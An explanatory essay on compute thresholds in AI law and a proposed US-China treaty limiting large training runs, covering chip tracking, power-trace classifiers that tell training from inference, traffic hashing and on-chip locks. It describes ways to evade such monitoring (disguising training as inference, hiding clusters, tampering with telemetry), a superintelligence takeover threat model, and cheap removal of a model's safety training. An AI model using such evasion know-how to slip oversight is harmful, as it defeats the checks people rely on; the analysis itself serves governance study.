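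The scenarios differ mainly in how much companies spend and how many of them stay near the frontier. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and about three models a year come close to the largest training run. The aggressive scenario includes a cluster worth $1 trillion. Epoch AI lowered its original spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that they implied too much demand for electricity.

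These counts are likely too low for any threshold far below the frontier, because they include only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or record-breaking. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which 156 met that test. A base model and its later versions also count as one model. That matches the Commission's approach when the same company makes all the versions, but another law could count each release separately. The forecast is eighteen months old, but its assumed growth in training compute still looks reasonable, since Epoch AI now estimates growth of about fivefold a year.

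### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will catch the wrong models. Her examples included small recent models that outperformed much larger, older ones. Llama 3 8B did better on standard tests than Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released about seven months earlier. By the 6-FLOP rule, training the Llama model took only a fifth as much compute.

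DeepSeek's V3 is a more troublesome example for the EU. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with about a twelfth of the training compute. Of the two, the AI Act presumes systemic risk only in Meta's model. The Commission could correct this by designating V3 as a model with systemic risk, but it would have to notice the model and justify the designation itself.

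*The LLM Mirage*, a January 2026 paper, argues more broadly that officials adopted compute because it is easy to measure, and came to define the "frontier" by what goes into a model instead of by its effects when people use it. A model's danger also depends on who has access to it, what tools it can operate and what it learned. The biological threshold in Biden's order was an attempt to account for the last of these. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024, saying that a law that applied only to the largest models might give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones. A year later he nonetheless signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties.

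These examples show that compute is a poor guide for comparing two particular models, especially from different years. They are weaker evidence against using it to identify models that deserve a closer look. Within a single generation, larger training runs still tend to produce better models, and Epoch AI finds a clear link between training compute and benchmark scores.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on this basis, also in 2024. They argued that training compute is the best available first filter because it rises with capability, is easy to measure in advance and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. They thought tests of the model, rather than its training compute, should determine which safety measures a developer must take. The EU broadly follows this scheme, since passing 10^25 FLOP leads to an evaluation and a developer can present evidence that the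 presumption is wrong.

Experts still disagree about compute thresholds. The paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions in the literature: the thresholds are desirable if lawmakers design them well, they are too poor a proxy to use, or they are acceptable only alongside more direct measures of risk. The more direct measures take more effort, however. Statistics on how people use a model would reveal more about harm than its training compute does, but they are harder to collect and exist only after release.

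### Which way should a threshold move?

Nearly everyone agrees that lawmakers should update the thresholds, but there are good arguments for both raising and lowering them. If a law is meant to cover the most advanced current models, its threshold should rise as training runs grow. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, as does the size of the AI Office's staff.

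If the aim is to catch any model that has reached a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. A threshold low enough to catch all such models would cover hundreds, including many from small companies and universities, so no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

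From 2027, a California agency must review the definitions in SB 53 each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold more quickly, but has not yet done so.

### Inference, distillation and later changes

A model's abilities also depend on how much inference its user pays for. A user can let a reasoning model write out more steps, or have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari compares the EU, US and British approaches and finds that none imposes a duty based on the amount of inference. In his hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. A model could therefore stay well under a training-compute threshold and still be very capable.

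The EU rule counts one kind of inference, the computation a developer uses to generate training data. That includes part of the compute used in distillation. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter "student" model trains on them. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Unless regulators also add the larger model's training compute, the student stays below the threshold, however much of the larger model's ability it has acquired. New York's legislature tried to address this in its June 2025 text, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

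Modification by other companies raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $18 million of chip time. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications are likely to reach these levels at present, and far smaller ones can remove a model's safety training, as researchers did with a Llama 2 model for $200.

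The high limit makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, and a lower one would overwhelm the AI Office with notifications. But compute is almost useless for identifying dangerous modifications. The rule leaves the original developer to consider, before releasing its model's parameters, what others could do with them with little compute.

Supporters of thresholds can answer part of the objection about inference. A threshold determines who must test a model, and the tests can allow as much reasoning time as a determined user could afford. More inference also improves the largest models, so those above the threshold are still likely to include the most capable. Neither point helps with models below the threshold, for which governments would need evidence of ability or use. The EU's power of designation is meant for these cases.

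Ansari examines how governments might regulate inference directly, such as through identity checks on customers and monitoring of requests. He rates 20 possible measures and finds that major providers already have the basic technology for 15. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The measures work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state. They also do little to control models that people run on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on privacy far more than asking a company for one number about a training run.

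### Adding company size and checking the numbers

A revenue test like California's spares small developers the full set of duties even when cheaper computing lets them pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If chips' performance per dollar improves by 30–49% a year, a run that costs $140 million now will cost between $28 million and $49 million in 2030.

A revenue test can miss developers whose sales lag behind their technical ability. Anthropic was already a leading developer in 2023 and spent $433 million on compute that year, but its revenue was well below $500 million. A test based on spending, like the one in New York's original text, would be better at covering a well-funded developer with few customers.

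All of these laws depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a training run that a company has failed to report. A large company would take a serious legal risk by lying, since its cloud contracts, electricity use and employees could reveal the lie. An honest dispute about what to count is more likely, particularly for a model close to the threshold.

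Cluster reports would give regulators a useful check. Officials who know that a company had 20,000 H100s for 100 days can calculate that, at 40% utilisation, it used at most about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The US order would have collected this kind of information about the very largest machines, but neither the EU's threshold nor California's requires it.

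## A proposed treaty limiting large training runs

The compute thresholds now in law determine which developers must test their models, report incidents or publish a safety plan, but they don't stop anyone from training a model. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would limit large training runs. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The researchers describe the numbers in the articles as best guesses that need further study.

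The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet look inside a model to confirm what goals it has, or set those goals by hand. The draft argues that a superintelligence built this way could permanently take control from humans, which would plausibly lead to human extinction. It would therefore halt the development of more capable general models, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing ones.

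### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree, so each would have a veto. Under the council, a technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

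The authors start with the United States and China because they lead in AI and can put pressure on other countries. If the United States stopped alone, the authors estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries would have little formal power, since the council could amend the treaty without their consent and decide whether to admit them as council members. By joining, they would keep their access to AI chips, which the treaty would deny to non-members.

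Taiwan is an awkward case because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there and China does not recognise its government. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The paper suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### The limits on training

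The costs in the table assume H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Training compute | Rule | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Under $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance and may monitor it | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions | Over $1.4 million |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and estimate how much compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. The body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

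These limits are very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the banned amount, Llama 3.1 405B about 38 times and Grok 4 about 500 times. GPT-3, from 2020, would have needed approval. The treaty would not withdraw existing models, but it would ban further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP, because many can be downloaded and someone could otherwise keep improving them.

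Like existing laws, the draft treaty uses compute as a stand-in for what models can do. It sets the threshold for the ban low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better training methods could reduce that amount.

### Sixteen chips

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. This threshold covers memory as well as speed, and it applies to chips in one place or on a fast shared network. Large data centres would stay where they are. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely.

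The number 16 comes from the training limits. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s deliver:

16 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Dividing 10^22 FLOP by that speed gives about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or five years. The paper's figures are 7.3 days and two years because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On either set of assumptions, someone with 16 chips could reach the level that requires approval within weeks, but would need years to reach the banned one. The rule would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

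Larger undeclared clusters could break the ban much sooner. The table again assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Its last column gives the paper's timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 H100s | 3 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
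| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |

The timetable differs slightly from the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. The authors evidently expect the smallest clusters to take longer.

New chips should be easier to control because so few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared facility, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally get permission to buy chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and pinging chips to check their location could help keep the register accurate.

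The treaty's proponents argue that old chips are worth tracking down, even though half of the world's AI capacity is less than nine months old, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A thousand forgotten H100s could still be used to break the ban in a month.

### Why the authors would also restrict research

Limiting compute would not by itself hold AI at its present level, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by an estimated factor of three each year in the proposal. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in 18 days without asking for permission.

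The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. It also restricts research that would undermine the treaty's checks, since new training methods could weaken limits on training runs. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 to assess whether a shortage of chips would slow this research anyway. Peter Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments and calculate the combined speed of the hardware.

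Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours.

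Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Barnett's test used eight chips, and the draft treaty would leave researchers with 16 unmonitored chips.

The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failures and most later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. It also covers only innovations in the main stage of training of openly documented models. The compute behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Tight limits would then block much more research, unless researchers learned to use less compute. The results support the proposal to restrict research as well as chips, but they don't show that governments could enforce a restriction on research.

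*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. They include interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside companies, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only suspected violations. Leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so governments could plausibly keep track of many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

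### Finding undeclared clusters

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI treaties. They divide enforcement into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits get lower.

Large sites are easy to find, as Epoch AI's satellite estimates of known data centres suggest. Detection becomes difficult below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. One classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, a site's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide,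 and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Sales records can also help investigators locate chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for. That is far more than anyone would need to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

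The draft relies heavily on whistleblowers to close this gap. A secret data centre needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher would also consider rewards, citing the US securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

Members could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this power, gives the inspected country no right of refusal, though no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The veto may make the treaty easier for the two governments to accept, but it also weakens the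 treaty where it is most needed, since these are the countries best able to run a large secret project.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors would need to know what the chips at declared sites were doing. The idea of a technical check goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. Inspectors would later take the logs from a sample of chips and check that the declared training run could have produced them. Both sides would run this check on a neutral computer that they trusted. Shavit described a system for others to build, and left the necessary secure protocols to future work.

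Several 2026 papers address the narrower problem of telling whether a chip is training a model or only running one (inference). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. Training produces a recognisable pattern in power use because the chip regularly stops processing data to update the model's parameters. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

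They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded 680 more examples. A version of the detector built to resist such tricks caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the four, even though it had not seen that trick before. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one chip in a laboratory, and a determined government might find better disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes further measurements on an H200, including training hidden within a declared inference job.

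*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a cheaper method that needs no extra sensors. Its classifier uses readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, without slowing them down, and the researchers tested it against operators who tried to deceive it. Inspectors would still need assurance that the chip's owner had not altered the readings, so measuring the power supply from outside has an advantage in this respect.

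A classifier of this kind can't detect whether an AI model is itself doing forbidden research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. Besides checking whether models were being trained, inspectors would then have to check what models were writing, which is harder and much more intrusive.

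### Recording a cluster's traffic

Inspectors might learn more from the data entering and leaving a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
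2. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data.
4. A secure facility checks that the data match the hashes, and that the declared work would have produced those results.

The inspectors never see the data directly, and the operator can monitor the line to make sure that they receive only hashes. The inspectors would not have to check every record. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

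Nobody has built the device. The researchers ran a small software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Purpose-built hardware should be far faster, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months. The design assumes that the cluster has no other outside connection, so inspectors would have to guard the building as well.

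### Building the rules into chips

Checks would need fewer inspectors if the chips could count their own operations or block forbidden work. The H100 already has similar counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist cheating by the chip's owner. More secure designs put a small monitoring processor and the AI chip inside a sealed case, or scatter thousands of tiny locks across the chip that would stop it from working unless it regularly received a valid licence. For one design, the estimate is that 10,000 locks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

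*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. On-chip metering has no working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. A system that requires several governments to approve a training run before the chips will start exists only as an idea.

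The paper suggests settling for chips that clearly show when someone has tampered with them, because no chip is likely to withstand every attack by a government that possesses it. Inspectors could then treat a broken seal as a reason to investigate. For now, a treaty would have to rely on people and cameras. The draft is written on that basis, and would have inspectors switch off any chips whose use they could not verify.

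### Objections and the authors' replies

The researchers proposing the treaty concede that governments do not currently want one. US vice president J. D. Vance gave the obvious reason in a 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues. Asked about a pause, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A treaty binding both countries would address this worry only if each could detect cheating by the other. The researchers hope that leaders will change their minds when they understand the danger, and want a text ready when they do.

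Many experts disagree about how great the danger is. The authors cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans. Most respondents put it lower. The authors argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic action, since governments regulate nuclear power and other industries to avoid far smaller risks. That argument is strong if the treaty would remove most of the risk, but weaker if a secret project could succeed anyway or if enforcing the treaty might start a war.

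If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member could enforce the treaty by sabotaging a forbidden project, seizing its chips or bombing the data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The treaty would spell this out to make the threat more effective and to attach conditions, including a ban on annexing territory. The threat would be much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

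The treaty would also mean giving up some benefits of AI development. Under the proposal, people could keep using current models and work on narrow applications would continue, which would preserve part of the industry. But the treaty would end or restrict much of the research that accounts for most of Anthropic's compute spending.

The authors doubt that AI systems will soon be able to do the research needed to make superintelligence safe, so they regard a shorter pause that relies on this as a gamble. Early systems may not be good enough, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. The authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but would rather prepare for a long one and end it early.

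Inspections could expose secrets that companies and governments want to protect. The draft limits inspectors to supervised access and forbids them to take data away, but it also requires the technical body to share everything it learns with the United States and China. An American developer would, in effect, be showing its training methods to Chinese officials. The traffic-recording device would expose much less, if it worked, but the draft still requires inspectors to examine the code before they approve a run.

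A system for monitoring researchers and computers could also help a repressive government. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of the 28 measures to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science. In the treaty paper, the authors argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could hold unrivalled power with almost no public oversight. This will not reassure readers who doubt that superintelligence is near, and the treaty would give governments the new powers immediately. The authors propose to limit these powers through narrow rules, transparency and shared international control.

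### Milder agreements

Governments could start by collecting and sharing information. The proposal describes a possible path of six stages, and the first two ban no training. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and making limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. The US order that President Trump revoked in 2025 required similar reports from companies, though only to their own government.

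The two governments could expand shared monitoring without agreeing to a ban. Inspectors might count chips and test the power sensors at a few declared sites, which would show whether the methods work before anything important depended on them. Neither government would have to give up a model or accept limits on research. But the inspectors' reports would not slow either government down, and one that learned it was behind might speed up. The reports would be most useful for preventing false alarms and making a stricter agreement possible later.

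Other proposals would ban only much larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three such proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
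| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

A higher limit is far easier to enforce. At 40% utilisation, someone trying to break the limit over a year would need about 80,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 80 to reach 10^24. Governments have a good chance of finding the larger cluster and very little chance of finding the smaller one. But 10^27 FLOP is twice what Grok 4 took, so companies could keep building models more powerful than today's. Anyone who thinks current models are already close to dangerous would reject such a limit, while people who are less worried may prefer it to a stricter one that inspectors can't enforce.

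### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the proposed treaty comes from nuclear arms control, and some of the parallels are good. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, so permanent monitoring of sensitive industrial sites is possible. Like nuclear fuel, AI chips come from a few specialised plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers a similar bargain, in which countries accept inspections and keep the peaceful benefits of the technology.

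Nuclear material is easier to supervise than chips because it gives off radiation and inspectors can weigh it. A chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. There are also many more places to search. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to hold 100 H100 chips.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, would also have to give up more than they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other countries promised not to acquire any. The MIRI draft would stop both of them from developing a technology that they are racing to improve. In this respect it is closer to the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles. Those two rivals accepted intrusive inspections, but such agreements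 can collapse. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

Nuclear controls have helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but they have not stopped every country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has lived with these failures. The proposed treaty's drafters believe the world could not survive even one superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear controls it is modeled on.

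Enforcement would also have to work faster than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a country that leaves that treaty may still need to produce the material for a bomb, whereas AI data centres would already be standing. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site like Colossus 2, the chips there could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes and match Grok 4's training compute in two weeks. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves, but a government that had decided to cheat would ignore both rules.

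The authors acknowledge this danger and mention that the two countries could address it by installing switches that let each disable the other's chips, putting important data centres in third countries, or destroying existing chips. The authors left these measures out of the draft to keep the benefits of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept.
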